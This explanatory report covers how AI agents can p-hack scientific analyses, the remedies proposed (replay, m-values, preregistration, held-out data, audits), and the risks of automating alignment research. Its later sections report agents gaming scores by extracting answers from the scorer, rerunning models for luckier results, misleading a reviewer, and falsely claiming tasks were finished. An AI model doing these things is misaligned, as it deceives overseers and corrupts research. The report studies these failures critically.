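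Registered Reports contain far more negative results than other papers. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* cites a comparison of 71 Registered Reports with 152 ordinary papers from the same outlets. Negative results made up 56% of the main outcomes in the Registered Reports and 4% in the ordinary papers. Some of this gap may come from the choice of hypotheses, because authors who expect a null result have good reason to pick a format that guarantees publication.

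Parapsychology offers a cleaner test, since most scientists think its true effects are zero. *Registered reports*, an analysis of 60 parapsychology papers, found that 28.4% of the tests in ordinary papers were significant, compared with 8.4% in papers whose plans had been registered in advance. If the true effects are zero, about 5% of honest tests should be significant, and 8.4% is within the margin of error of that.

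The Registered Report format doesn't seem to make research less novel. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 Registered Reports with similar ordinary papers and rated the Registered Reports much higher for rigour and about the same for novelty.

### Registering an analysis after running it

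Registered Reports work only if researchers don't know the results when they write the plan. *Registered reports in forensic science* notes that when the data already exist, researchers have to submit the plan before looking at them. For a public dataset, the journal has to take their word for it. An agent can download the data, try 100 specifications in 15 minutes, and then write a plan that presents the best one as a prediction. If the journal accepted this plan, it would be promising to publish a false positive.

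People could always cheat this way, but it used to take much more work. The obvious remedy is to require data that the researchers can't have seen. For example, researchers who want to use the US health survey NHANES could register a plan and wait for the next release. Spick and colleagues favour mandatory preregistration, which would work for new data but not for files that thousands of people have already downloaded.

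Agents also make one stricter form of preregistration practical. A researcher can give a fresh agent a description of the dataset without the data, have it write the whole analysis as code, register the code, and run it once. The agent can't have looked at the data before writing the analysis, because it had no access to them. Registered code also leaves less room for deviation than a plan in words, which matters because Claude Code often ignored its own decision rules in the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues. But a researcher who has already seen the data can still steer the agent through the prompt, and the model may have been trained on papers about the dataset. In the minimum-wage test by Gunsilius and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the original 1994 paper in 18.7% of its runs.

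*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes that machine learning researchers adopt preregistration before a crisis forces them to. It argues that the habits that inflated false positives in psychology, such as stopping data collection when the result looks good or switching outcomes, have close equivalents in experiments that use AI agents as participants.

### The significance threshold that helped repair genetics

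Spick and colleagues credit several reforms with making genetics more reliable: much stricter significance thresholds, meta-analyses that pool many studies, preregistration, and reporting standards. Because geneticists adopted these reforms together, it's hard to tell how much the stricter thresholds helped on their own.

Scans of the whole genome usually use a significance threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 0.05 divided by the roughly one million independent common variants. In Ioannidis's schizophrenia example, ten of 100,000 variants are really linked to the disease and power is 60%. The ordinary threshold of 0.05 would yield about six real links and 5,000 false ones. At 5 × 10⁻⁸, there would be one false link in every 200 such scans. Even if power fell to 10%, nearly all the reported links would be real.

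A significance threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ would make it much harder for an agent to p-hack noise. The agent would need about 14 million independent tests to have an even chance of at least one false positive. But the threshold would also miss many true effects. A trial with 80% power at 0.05 has only about 0.4% power at 5 × 10⁻⁸, and would need a sample five times as large to get back to 80%. Geneticists could pool samples from many laboratories to get enough data, which most social scientists can't do.

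Geneticists also knew roughly how many tests they were running, because they tested each variant with a standard model. An agent can vary the hypothesis, the sample and the model, so nobody knows how many tests to divide the 0.05 threshold by. And no threshold helps with confounding, as when poverty leads to both a poor diet and depression.

More radically, Spick and colleagues suggest that journals could stop publishing simple associations from open datasets and treat them as already available online, since anyone can now compute them.

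### Selective replay

Researchers can reset an agent and rerun it with no memory of its first attempt, which they can't do with a human analyst. Gunsilius and colleagues use these reruns to estimate how strongly an agent's choice of analysis depended on the result. Their measure, λ, is the probability that the agent chooses an analysis when that analysis gives a p-value at least as low as the reported one, divided by the overall probability that the agent chooses it.

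Call the reported p-value u. If there is no real effect and the researcher fixed the analysis in advance, the probability of a p-value of u or lower is simply u. But readers only see this analysis if the agent chose it, so they need the probability of such a low p-value given that choice. By Bayes' rule:

P(p ≤ u | chosen) = P(p ≤ u) × P(chosen | p ≤ u) / P(chosen) = u × λ

The corrected p-value is therefore λ × p. If an agent reports p = 0.03 and λ is 2.42, the corrected value is about 0.073, which is no longer significant. If the agent would have chosen the same analysis regardless of the result, λ is 1 and the p-value doesn't change. If it reports an analysis only when p is below 0.05, λ is 20 and a p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.6.

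To estimate λ, Gunsilius and colleagues do the following:

1. Run the agent once on the full data and keep its code.
2. Draw many random subsamples, often a tenth of the data each, and run that code on all of them. Sort them into those where the p-value is at least as low as the original and those where it is higher.
3. Give a fresh agent the original prompt and one of the subsamples. Repeat this for a few hundred subsamples from both groups.
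4. Count how often the fresh agents choose the same model and hypothesis in each group, and calculate λ from the two rates.

Sorting comes first because running the agent takes much longer than running the code, up to 157,000 times as long in some experiments. The subsamples also have to look like real datasets. In early tests, agents noticed that the sample size didn't match the documentation and spent part of the analysis trying to explain why.

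The value of 2.42 comes from GPT-6-Luna's analysis of immigration and support for welfare. Fresh agents chose the original analysis in 79 of 500 subsamples where it looked at least as significant as before (15.8%), and in 32 of 500 where it didn't (6.4%). Weighting these rates by how common each kind of dataset would be if there were no real effect gives an overall rate of 6.5%, and 15.8 / 6.5 is about 2.42. Multiplying the original p-value of 0.0123 by 2.42 gives a corrected p-value of 0.030, so the result is still significant even though the agent had clearly favoured it.

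The simulations are a harder test because the agents searched far more aggressively. In most simulations, λ was between 10 and 22, close to the value expected from an agent that reports only significant results.

| Data | Agent's own result significant | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 99 simulated trials of a job programme with no effect | 98% | 5.1% |
| 102 datasets from three published studies, with a fake treatment | 97% | 5.9% |
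| 99 simulated trials, programme raises employment by 6.2 points | 100% | 49.5% |
| 99 simulated trials, programme raises employment by 9.6 points | 100% | 87.9% |

The correction lowers the false-positive rate almost exactly to the intended level, partly because it treats a result as not significant when λ can't be estimated. This happened in 19 of the 99 trials with no effect, because none of the 640 fresh agents chose the original analysis.

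Correcting by replay also misses some real effects. The corrected results detected the smaller effect 49.5% of the time, while a test of employment fixed in advance would have detected it 79% of the time. Running the agents' chosen analyses on new data of the same size would have detected it 68% of the time, so new data are better than replay if a researcher can get them.

Replay still improves on the agents' own corrections. In the minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 specifications and adjusted its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, while replay gave 0.053. On other subsamples of the same data, Sol counted anywhere from 6 to 194 tests, so the size of its correction was largely arbitrary. In the simulations with no effect, agents never returned the corrected p-value as their headline finding.

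### What selective replay assumes

The most important assumption is that the researcher wrote the prompt before seeing the data and didn't revise it in response to the results. Suppose someone tries ten prompts and submits the most convenient analysis. Replaying the prompt behind that analysis measures the agent's preference for favourable results but not the researcher's, so λ could be close to 1 for a heavily p-hacked finding. Many people work with agents this way, looking at the output and asking for changes.

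The agent also has to describe its analysis accurately, write code that does what it describes, and judge correctly whether two analyses match. Gunsilius and colleagues call the assumption that it does all this "trust your agent". In the minimum-wage study, they had a stronger model check GPT-6-Luna's matches, which helps with the third requirement.

The method estimates λ from small subsamples but uses it to correct a result from the full data. If the agent behaves differently with less data, the correction will be wrong, and more replays won't fix it. The method also needs independent units, such as people or whole countries, which rules out most time series. If the request is open-ended, the agent may run a different analysis almost every time, leaving too few matches to estimate anything.

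Replay is affordable for an important result but not for every regression. The experiments used between 240 and 3,000 replays per result. At the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid for a different task, replaying one result would cost about $400 to $5,000.

### The m-value and Agentic Bootstrap

Selective replay keeps the prompt fixed and varies the data, whereas Miao and colleagues keep the data fixed and vary the analysis. Their m-value is the chance that another reasonable analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. It is calculated by doubling the smaller of two shares, the share of analyses with a result at least as high as the reported one and the share with a result at least as low. If 2% of reasonable analyses give an estimate at least as negative as the published one, the m-value is 0.04.

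Nobody has a list of all the reasonable analyses, so Miao and colleagues use agents to generate a sample, a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap. For the immigration question, a language model wrote instructions for pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral researchers. Twenty agents of each kind fitted 100 specifications apiece, about 6,000 in total. An AI reviewer removed those with major errors, which left 4,392. The set cost about $100 to produce, and anyone can compare any number of published results on the same question with it.

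The middle 95% of the agents' estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis. For this question, then, the choice among reasonable analyses created much more uncertainty than the choice of survey respondents, although a typical paper reports only the uncertainty from the choice of respondents.

Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by 42 human teams. If the teams had in effect picked analyses at random from the agents' set, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents.

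Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting, and it probably is. But about a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried, so some of those analyses may be unusual because people and agents work differently. A few unconventional teams could also account for much of the excess, since there were only 42.

### Who decides which analyses are reasonable?

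An m-value depends on the set of analyses used to calculate it. Miao and colleagues chose which decisions the agents could vary, one language model chose the viewpoints, and another judged which analyses were sound. The judging model agreed with the majority of human reviewers only 70% of the time. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding an extremely anti-immigration persona could make a very negative estimate look ordinary, even if the data and the estimate stayed the same. An author who chooses the personas can therefore make their own estimate look more typical.

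Miao and colleagues partly answer this objection by rebuilding the set with a different agent, Codex running GPT-5.4. For 93% of the human results, the two sets agreed on whether the m-value was below 0.05. However, newer models may produce less varied analyses. When Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the persona experiment with Sonnet 4.6, they got the original result, but the effect of the personas disappeared with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna. If agents with opposite instructions analyse the data in much the same way, the set will be too narrow and will make sound but uncommon analyses look suspicious.

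An extreme result can still be correct. If most analysts make the same mistake, the one who avoids it will have a low m-value. And an ordinary m-value doesn't show that the agent chose its analysis impartially. GPT-6-Luna's immigration result had an unremarkable m-value of 0.23, but replay showed that the agent favoured the result when it was significant.

The m-value is most useful as a reason to ask questions. A journal that uses it should choose the personas, models and review criteria itself, before authors submit their results.

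### Preregistering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Researchers also use language models to measure outcomes, for example to decide from food diaries whether people ate less after a diet programme. This gives them another way to p-hack, which is to reword the prompt or change the settings until the model's answers show the desired effect. Ordinary preregistration can't prevent this, because the model is always available and researchers can try different prompts and settings before registering.

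Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way round the problem:

1. Develop the prompts and settings on current models.
2. Register them, along with the statistical test, the rules for handling invalid answers, and precise criteria for which future models are eligible.
3. Wait until a company releases an eligible model.
4. Run the study on the first one, and report the result.

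A researcher can't tune a prompt to a model that hasn't been released yet. Thomas and colleagues tested whether prompts tuned to one model would still work on the next, using 20 models and 11 combinations of prompts and settings. One task was to spot AI-written peer reviews in a set from 2020, when presumably none existed. The other was to say which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, and the second day did about half the time. They counted a combination as a successful hack if it led the model to label at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or to pick the second day at least 53% of the time.

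Most hacks failed on the next model: 17 of 23 in the review task and 32 of 44 in the diary task. Thomas and colleagues also followed their own procedure. They registered the experiment in March 2026 and ran it on Grok 4.20, which came out six days later, and six of seven hacks failed. Real effects, by contrast, appeared about as often on the next model as in a repeat on the same model.

The diary results are weaker evidence than they look, because with only 100 diary pairs a model can easily reach 53% by chance. About a quarter of all the valid results did so, so an untuned prompt would fail on the next model about three times in four. Tuned prompts failed 73% of the time, which means tuning gave almost no advantage on the next model. That is encouraging, but it also suggests that many of the "hacks" were luck. Only two of the 44 reached 59%, the level that Thomas and colleagues say a conventional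 significance test would require.

Using a newer model without registering anything would protect less. Four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked with at least one of the 11 combinations, and a researcher free to search would find one that works. A researcher who does register could still register many versions in secret and report the one that works. AsPredicted makes this harder by blocking near-duplicate submissions, and OSF does so by making registrations public after a set period.

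The delay is short, with a median wait of about ten days for a new model. But the method guards only against tuning the instrument. If an agent has found a chance pattern in a fixed dataset, the next model will find the same pattern. The method also doesn't help when successive models share a bias, such as a tendency to mistake polished prose for AI writing.

### Data the agent can't see

The simplest workflow rule is to withhold part of the data until the agent has committed to an analysis, while letting it search the rest freely. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) uses a version of this rule. After one agent proposes a hypothesis, a second agent with no memory of the search runs a single test to try to falsify it on a fresh batch of 100 queries.

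Splitting a dataset reduces power. A test with 80% power on the full sample has about 51% on half of it, which is close to the power that selective replay achieved for the smaller employment effect. An agent searching only half the data would also sometimes pick the wrong outcome to test, so replay may do slightly better when new data are unavailable. But splitting requires no assumptions about how the agent behaves.

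Held-out data must be stored where the agent can't read them, preferably on a server run by someone else, because an instruction not to open a file isn't enough. Even then, an agent that gets a score after every attempt will gradually tune its analysis to the held-out data. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) cites two statistical tools that help. The reusable holdout limits how much each answer reveals about the held-out data. Online false-discovery control keeps a stream of tests within a fixed error budget, even if nobody knows in advance how many tests there will be. Both work only if every test goes through the system that applies them.

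### Releasing logs and code

Luo and colleagues recommend requiring authors to submit trace logs and code with AI-generated papers. This would take them very little work, because agents produce the records anyway. It would also help expose p-hacking because, as Miao and colleagues point out, agents can record every analysis they try, which human analysts rarely do.

Reviewers should pay more attention to what an agent did than to how it explained its choices. In the immigration study, GPT-6-Luna ran the same regression on six outcomes and described the extra ones as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". It then chose the outcome with "the clearest negative estimate". Some logs are incomplete because GPT models return only summaries of their reasoning. A researcher can also explore the data in one session and submit the log of another. If the research platform automatically logged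 every session that used the data, that log would be much harder to fake than one the author uploads.

### Fixed formats and session audits

Meta applies these rules to its agent for A/B tests. Ordinary code produces all of the agent's numbers, and its finished reports must pass an automatic check (Daley and colleagues, presented at a conference in November 2026). If a required section is empty, or a table doesn't trace back to the output of an approved tool, the agent has to fix the report.

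The fixed format made repeated reports more alike, so people could compare them and notice when something was missing. There is also some evidence on accuracy. When Daley and colleagues connected the agent to a question-and-answer forum, where it had no template and no outputs to cite, its answers became meaningfully less correct, as judged by another language model, though the forum questions may also have been harder.

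None of this prevents p-hacking. A four-week experiment contains 22 different seven-day periods, and the agent can check them all in seconds. Meta therefore audits completed sessions for searches across metrics or time periods, data excluded after someone saw the results, and experiments extended in the hope of a better result. Staff can still explore freely when debugging, but product launch decisions are supposed to rest on the metrics, success criteria and duration that staff set beforehand. Daley and colleagues report no figures on whether the audits have reduced p-hacking.

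A company can do this more easily than a journal because it owns the data, the agent and the logs. Even so, written instructions were a weak point because the agent loads them only when they seem relevant. If it fails to load one, it breaks the rule without any error message.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Main cost | Guards against | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered Reports | Review before the study, and usually new data | Changing the analysis after seeing results; unpublished null results | Authors who have already looked at the data |
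| Genetics-style threshold | About five times the sample for the same power | Lucky results from very large searches | Confounding |
| Selective replay | Hundreds or thousands of agent runs per result | The agent's preference for favourable results | Prompts revised after seeing results; coding errors |
| m-value | About $100 per question | Results that few other analyses support | Mistakes that most analyses share |
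| Preregistering for the next model | A median wait of about ten days | Prompts tuned to the result | Lucky patterns in the data; biases that models share |
| Held-out data | Part of the sample | Any search of the visible data | Repeated use of the hidden data; confounding |
| Logs and code | Reviewers' time | Undisclosed analyses | Sessions outside the log |
| Fixed formats and audits | Engineering and control of the platform | Invented numbers and missing sections; searches that the audit detects | Work done elsewhere |

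A researcher who can collect new data, or hold some back, should usually do that first, because it works whether the agent, the researcher or both did the searching. Selective replay makes most sense for old datasets that nobody can extend, such as the minimum-wage survey, and only if the researcher can show that the prompt came first. Showing that would take a registration or a complete log, so the statistical correction depends on the workflow rules. The m-value doesn't require the original prompt or even the original agent, so it is the only one of the three AI-specific methods that a sceptical reader could apply to a paper published years ago, if the data are available.

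## What changes when the automated research is about the safety of AI?

Alignment research is the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Most of it consists of writing code, training models and interpreting experiments, so agents that do it can p-hack, overstate their results and share blind spots as they do in other fields. But mistakes about safety can be harder to correct. If agents wrongly conclude that coffee improves memory, someone can run another trial, whereas a developer may deploy a very powerful model that agents wrongly judged safe, and there may then be no chance to correct the mistake.

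### The plan

The plan to automate alignment research predates the agents that now do some of it. In 2023, OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, which aimed to solve the alignment of superintelligent AI within four years. The AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the team's plan to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then use it to solve the remaining problems.

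Leike, now at Anthropic, still favours this approach. In *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), he argues that people don't have to align a superintelligence themselves if they have a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it. He expects people to be able to check the model's work because it would be working at a human level in their own field.

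The main reason to automate safety research is speed. AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, and Anthropic wants safety research to keep pace. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how far AI companies have already delegated their research. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still set the overall direction and decide whether to deploy a model, but they see very little of what the agents do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff read about 50 of them, which is at most about one in a million of all transcripts, flagged or not.

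These figures cover all of Anthropic's AI research, and the monitors look for harmful behaviour, not bad science. The figures don't measure how carefully anyone checks an important alignment result. But agents already do far more work than people could read.

### Why nobody may get to correct the mistake

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, makes the most detailed case that this plan could go wrong. The paper describes a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last. People and many copies of the first model, Agent 0, do the research needed to judge whether the next, Agent 1, is safe. If Agent 1 seems safe, it helps to judge Agent 2, and so on, with agents doing more of the work each time.

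Each round has to end with an estimate of the probability that the next model is not pursuing a hidden objective, which Bowkis and colleagues call an overall safety assessment. Agents could ruin the plan by sabotaging the research, but Bowkis and colleagues set that possibility aside and argue that the assessment could be badly wrong even if no agent tries to deceive anyone.

Scientists often reach wrong conclusions, but most fields recover. In the 19th century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the luminiferous aether. They gave up this idea after an 1887 experiment by Michelson and Morley and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. Physics didn't need every physicist to have good judgement, because later experiments corrected their mistakes. Correction by experiment works less well in fields where hypotheses are hard to test, such as psychology.

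In alignment research, the decisive test would be to put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and see whether it does. If the test showed that the safety assessment was wrong, the developer would find out too late to prevent the harm. By then the unsafe model may also have helped to assess its successor.

The argument applies mainly to models more capable than today's. With current models, trial and error has worked fairly well. Leike reports that early versions of Claude Opus 4 showed record rates of deception, and that Anthropic fixed most of it before release. But he says researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models produce.

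### Tasks that people judge badly

Because the decisive test is too dangerous, researchers instead run honesty tests, study weaker models that they have trained to misbehave, or look for warning signs in a model's internal activity. They then have to decide what the results imply about the model they want to deploy. Medical researchers face a similar problem when they measure a drug's effect on blood pressure because they can't wait to see whether it prevents deaths.

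Bowkis and colleagues call this kind of decision a hard-to-supervise task, meaning one that has no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. A task without a clear test can still be easy to supervise. Few people could write a rule for recognising a bus in a photograph, but almost everyone can tell whether an answer is right. It is harder to tell whether someone has correctly judged what an experiment on a small model implies about a much more capable one. If experts tend to make the same mistake, asking more of them won't help, and training an agent on their feedback will teach it the mistake.

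Even routine work requires judgements of this kind. An agent that tries to provoke a model into misbehaving has to choose which behaviours to look for, build the scenario, interpret ambiguous transcripts and decide what to report. In the immigration experiment by Miao and colleagues, choices that small were enough to move the agents' estimates towards their assigned beliefs.

Research on making models more capable has less of this problem, since developers can usually train a model and check whether it improved on a benchmark.

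### Why agents' errors may be harder to spot

Human alignment researchers also misjudge what their experiments show. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors would be harder to find in agents' work:

1. **Optimisation pressure.** Training rewards agents for work that people approve of. It removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
2. **Alien mistakes.** Agents may go wrong in ways that no human would, so reviewers don't think to look. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and thereby tell the model under test what the test is for.
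3. **More correlated research.** Agents that share weights, training methods and data will tend to make the same errors.
4. **Volume.** Agents can produce far more studies than people can, which creates more ways for studies to depend on each other and puts reviewers under pressure to hurry.
5. **Arguments people can't follow.** A solution for superintelligent AI may rest on concepts that humans don't understand, in which case they can't find the errors at all.

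The evidence for correlated errors is fairly good. AI reviewers' scores agree with each other much more than with human experts' scores, and the statistical models Codex built were more alike than those people built. The evidence on optimisation pressure is weaker. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time. These are serious failures, but the testers caught them, so they don't show that errors are becoming harder to catch. Nobody has yet compared how many errors survive review in alignment research done by agents and by people. The worry about arguments people can't understand is a prediction about future systems.

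### Ten sound studies and one wrong conclusion

An assessment can also be wrong even when every study behind it is correct. Suppose researchers think there is a 50% chance that a new model is unsafe, and it then passes all ten tests they run. A safe model would pass every test, while an unsafe one would pass each test half the time. If the tests are independent, an unsafe model had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten, so the probability that the model is unsafe falls to about 0.1%.

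Now suppose that all ten tests share an assumption. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all rely on the persona selection model, a theory that explains a language model's behaviour by the character that its training has selected. Say there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is wrong, and that an unsafe model would then pass all ten tests anyway. The chance that an unsafe model passes everything is

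0.10 + 0.90 × (1/1,024) ≈ 0.101

A safe model always passes, and the model was equally likely to be safe or unsafe at the start. The probability that it is unsafe is therefore 0.101 / (1 + 0.101), or about 9%. That is more than 90 times the figure for independent tests, even though nobody made a mistake in any of the ten studies.

| Tests the model has passed | Probability that it is unsafe |
|---|---|
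| None | 50% |
| Ten independent tests | 0.1% |
| Ten tests with a 10% chance that one shared assumption voids them all | 9.2% |
| A hundred such tests | 9.1% |
| Ten such tests, plus one that doesn't need the assumption | 4.8% |
| Two sets of ten, each with its own 10% risk of this kind | 1.0% |

Adding ninety tests of the same kind barely reduces the risk, while adding one of a different kind nearly halves it. This is a problem for a plan whose main attraction is that agents can run very many studies. Leike suggests asking models to replicate the most interesting results many times. That would expose results that were due to chance, but not a faulty assumption that all the replications share.

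The answer also depends almost entirely on the 10% figure, which is a guess. If the assumption has a 1% chance of failing, the risk is about 1%, and if it has a 30% chance, the risk is about 23%. Estimating that chance is itself a hard-to-supervise task, and researchers may not know that the assumption exists.

The dependence can also change suddenly. Bowkis and colleagues describe a model that learns to influence its own training, which would invalidate every earlier study that had assumed this couldn't happen. Basing the assessment on a few key papers leaves fewer connections to work out but doesn't solve the problem, because if an agent picks the papers, the whole assessment depends on its judgement of which ones matter.

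### The April study: training a strong model with a weak one

Anthropic has tested agents on real alignment problems twice. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, had agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. The weak model stands in for humans who may one day have to supervise systems smarter than themselves.

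The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. For a teacher score of 60%, a best possible score of 80% and a student score of 75%, the PGR is 0.75.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer, and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days, sharing their results and code. They reached a PGR of 0.97 after a combined 800 hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000.

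The human figure measures how well existing methods work after careful tuning, not the best that people could invent. The agents' figure is probably somewhat inflated, because they could submit unlimited attempts and see each score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method also worked on other tasks, scoring 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging code, which was still twice the human baseline. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code.

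When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the margin of error. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the original study identifies it as one that had scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may still be untested at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that they set up the trial badly, but also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on.

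The agents also gamed the measure in four ways:

- They found shortcuts in the data. In mathematics, for example, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so an agent could ignore the teacher.
- They trained the same model repeatedly with different random seeds, kept the luckiest version and used it to train the next one.
- They extracted correct answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up.
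- They ran the code they were supposed to judge, which told them whether it worked without any help from the weak model.

Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. However, the researchers had predicted none of the four, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Some of the shortcuts also worked on test data that the researchers had deliberately made different from the training data, so they would have passed a standard check for whether a method generalises.

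### The August study: ten known failures

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*) gave agents a broader task. They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks. For each, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to find ways to train it out of a small open model.

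Chen and colleagues had evidently learned from the April study. The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once and never saw the test questions. Before each training run, they wrote a short paper describing the method and, much as in preregistration, couldn't change it after seeing the result. A separate copy of Opus 4.8 checked that the code matched the description and broke no rules. The system rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's other abilities, as measured by three standard tests.

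The leading method beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The improvements also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and, in almost every case, to Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor tries to provoke misbehaviour over several turns. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the results did not generalise. The failures became less common but did not disappear. In the sycophancy runs used to compare the complete system with simpler versions, the complete system closed only 23% to 29% of the gap to a perfect score.

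For a human baseline, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

Chen and colleagues say this isn't a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. They also contributed only about four ideas per failure, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts per failure. If all 150 methods were equally good, random variation would still put the top score around 2.6 standard errors too high. The comparison does show that trying many ideas can beat carefully considering a few when a reliable score is available.

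The agents did about as well in thirty runs that began with a researcher's proposal as in thirty where they chose their own direction, though all the agents had read the same human-written literature.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In eight, the agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a method that broke the rules. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from a cheating attempt. But the monitor was another copy of Opus 4.8, so it may have missed cheating that the agents didn't recognise.

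One experiment came close to the staged plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the resulting model scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit, so the score is weak evidence about behaviour the audit doesn't cover.

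### What the two studies can and can't settle

Both studies used problems with a numerical score. Anthropic calls the April problem "unusually well-suited to automation", and Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to research that is hard to supervise. The studies therefore support Leike's claim that agents can already make progress where researchers have found something to measure. They don't refute Bowkis and colleagues, because Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to optimise alignment metrics in the early stages of the plan and cite the April study as an example.

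| Claim by Bowkis and colleagues | What the studies found |
|---|---|
| Success on a stand-in measure may not carry over to the real goal | In April, one method gave no clear gain on a production model. In August, gains carried over to other tests, though these were stand-ins too |
| Agents exploit what their evaluators overlook | In April, agents found four unforeseen ways to game the score. In August, monitors caught cheating in 2.4% of attempts |
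| Agents' research is highly correlated | In April, agents settled on similar ideas unless they had different starting points. In August, 98% of the methods for sycophancy used the same basic approach |
| People can't reliably judge agents' work on hard-to-supervise tasks | Not tested |
| People or agents will combine sound studies wrongly | Not tested |

The two untested claims matter most to the argument. To test them, researchers would need tasks where they know the right answer but the people judging the agents don't.

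The studies also shift the difficult judgement to whoever designs the benchmarks. Wen and colleagues expect this to become the main bottleneck in alignment research. Agents can't reduce a failure that nobody has thought to measure, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some dangerous failures may be too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

People still seem to be better at this part of the work. *Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) studied agents that create benchmarks and found that humans still play a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas, and that current agents can't reliably locate reward hacks. The August finding that human ideas made no difference came from a setting where people had already chosen the benchmarks and the agents only had to improve the scores. So human guidance may matter a great deal when deciding what to measure, but very little after that.

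### Can people judge alignment research like other science?

Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. His *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) divides research by how people evaluate it. Some work has a single number to improve, as in the two Anthropic studies. Much of the rest resembles normal science, where researchers ask whether an experiment was well designed, what else could explain the result, and what a further experiment would show. People evaluate conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, almost entirely by thinking and arguing.

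Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research is normal science. Physicists and biologists have a good record of judging such work, even without a simple score, so he is fairly optimistic that people can judge it when AI agents do it. The agents would only have to match top human experts. Since companies also want to automate biology and other sciences, they have strong commercial reasons to work out how to evaluate automated research.

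He is much less confident about conceptual research, because people have a poor record of settling conceptual questions. He proposes automating empirical research first, then using it to find better ways of checking conceptual work, for example by running many experiments on AI debate and similar methods.

Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues less than it first appears. He accepts that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. In the example above, ten sound results led to the wrong answer at that step. He also concedes that mistakes in other sciences may matter less, and that the better methods could arrive too late if AI progress speeds up sharply.

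Carlsmith and Bowkis and colleagues disagree mainly about how much hard-to-supervise work the plan needs, and how early. Carlsmith cautiously expects that ordinary empirical research will be enough to build an AI researcher as good as the best humans, with people doing most of the conceptual work. Bowkis and colleagues think the research requires hard judgements from the beginning, in the details of individual experiments. Neither side has measured how often those details change a conclusion. Robustness results from social science suggest that they often do, since about a quarter of competent reanalyses in that field did not support the original claim. The problem may be smaller in machine learning, where experiments are easier to repeat.

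### Will people simply trust AI research less?

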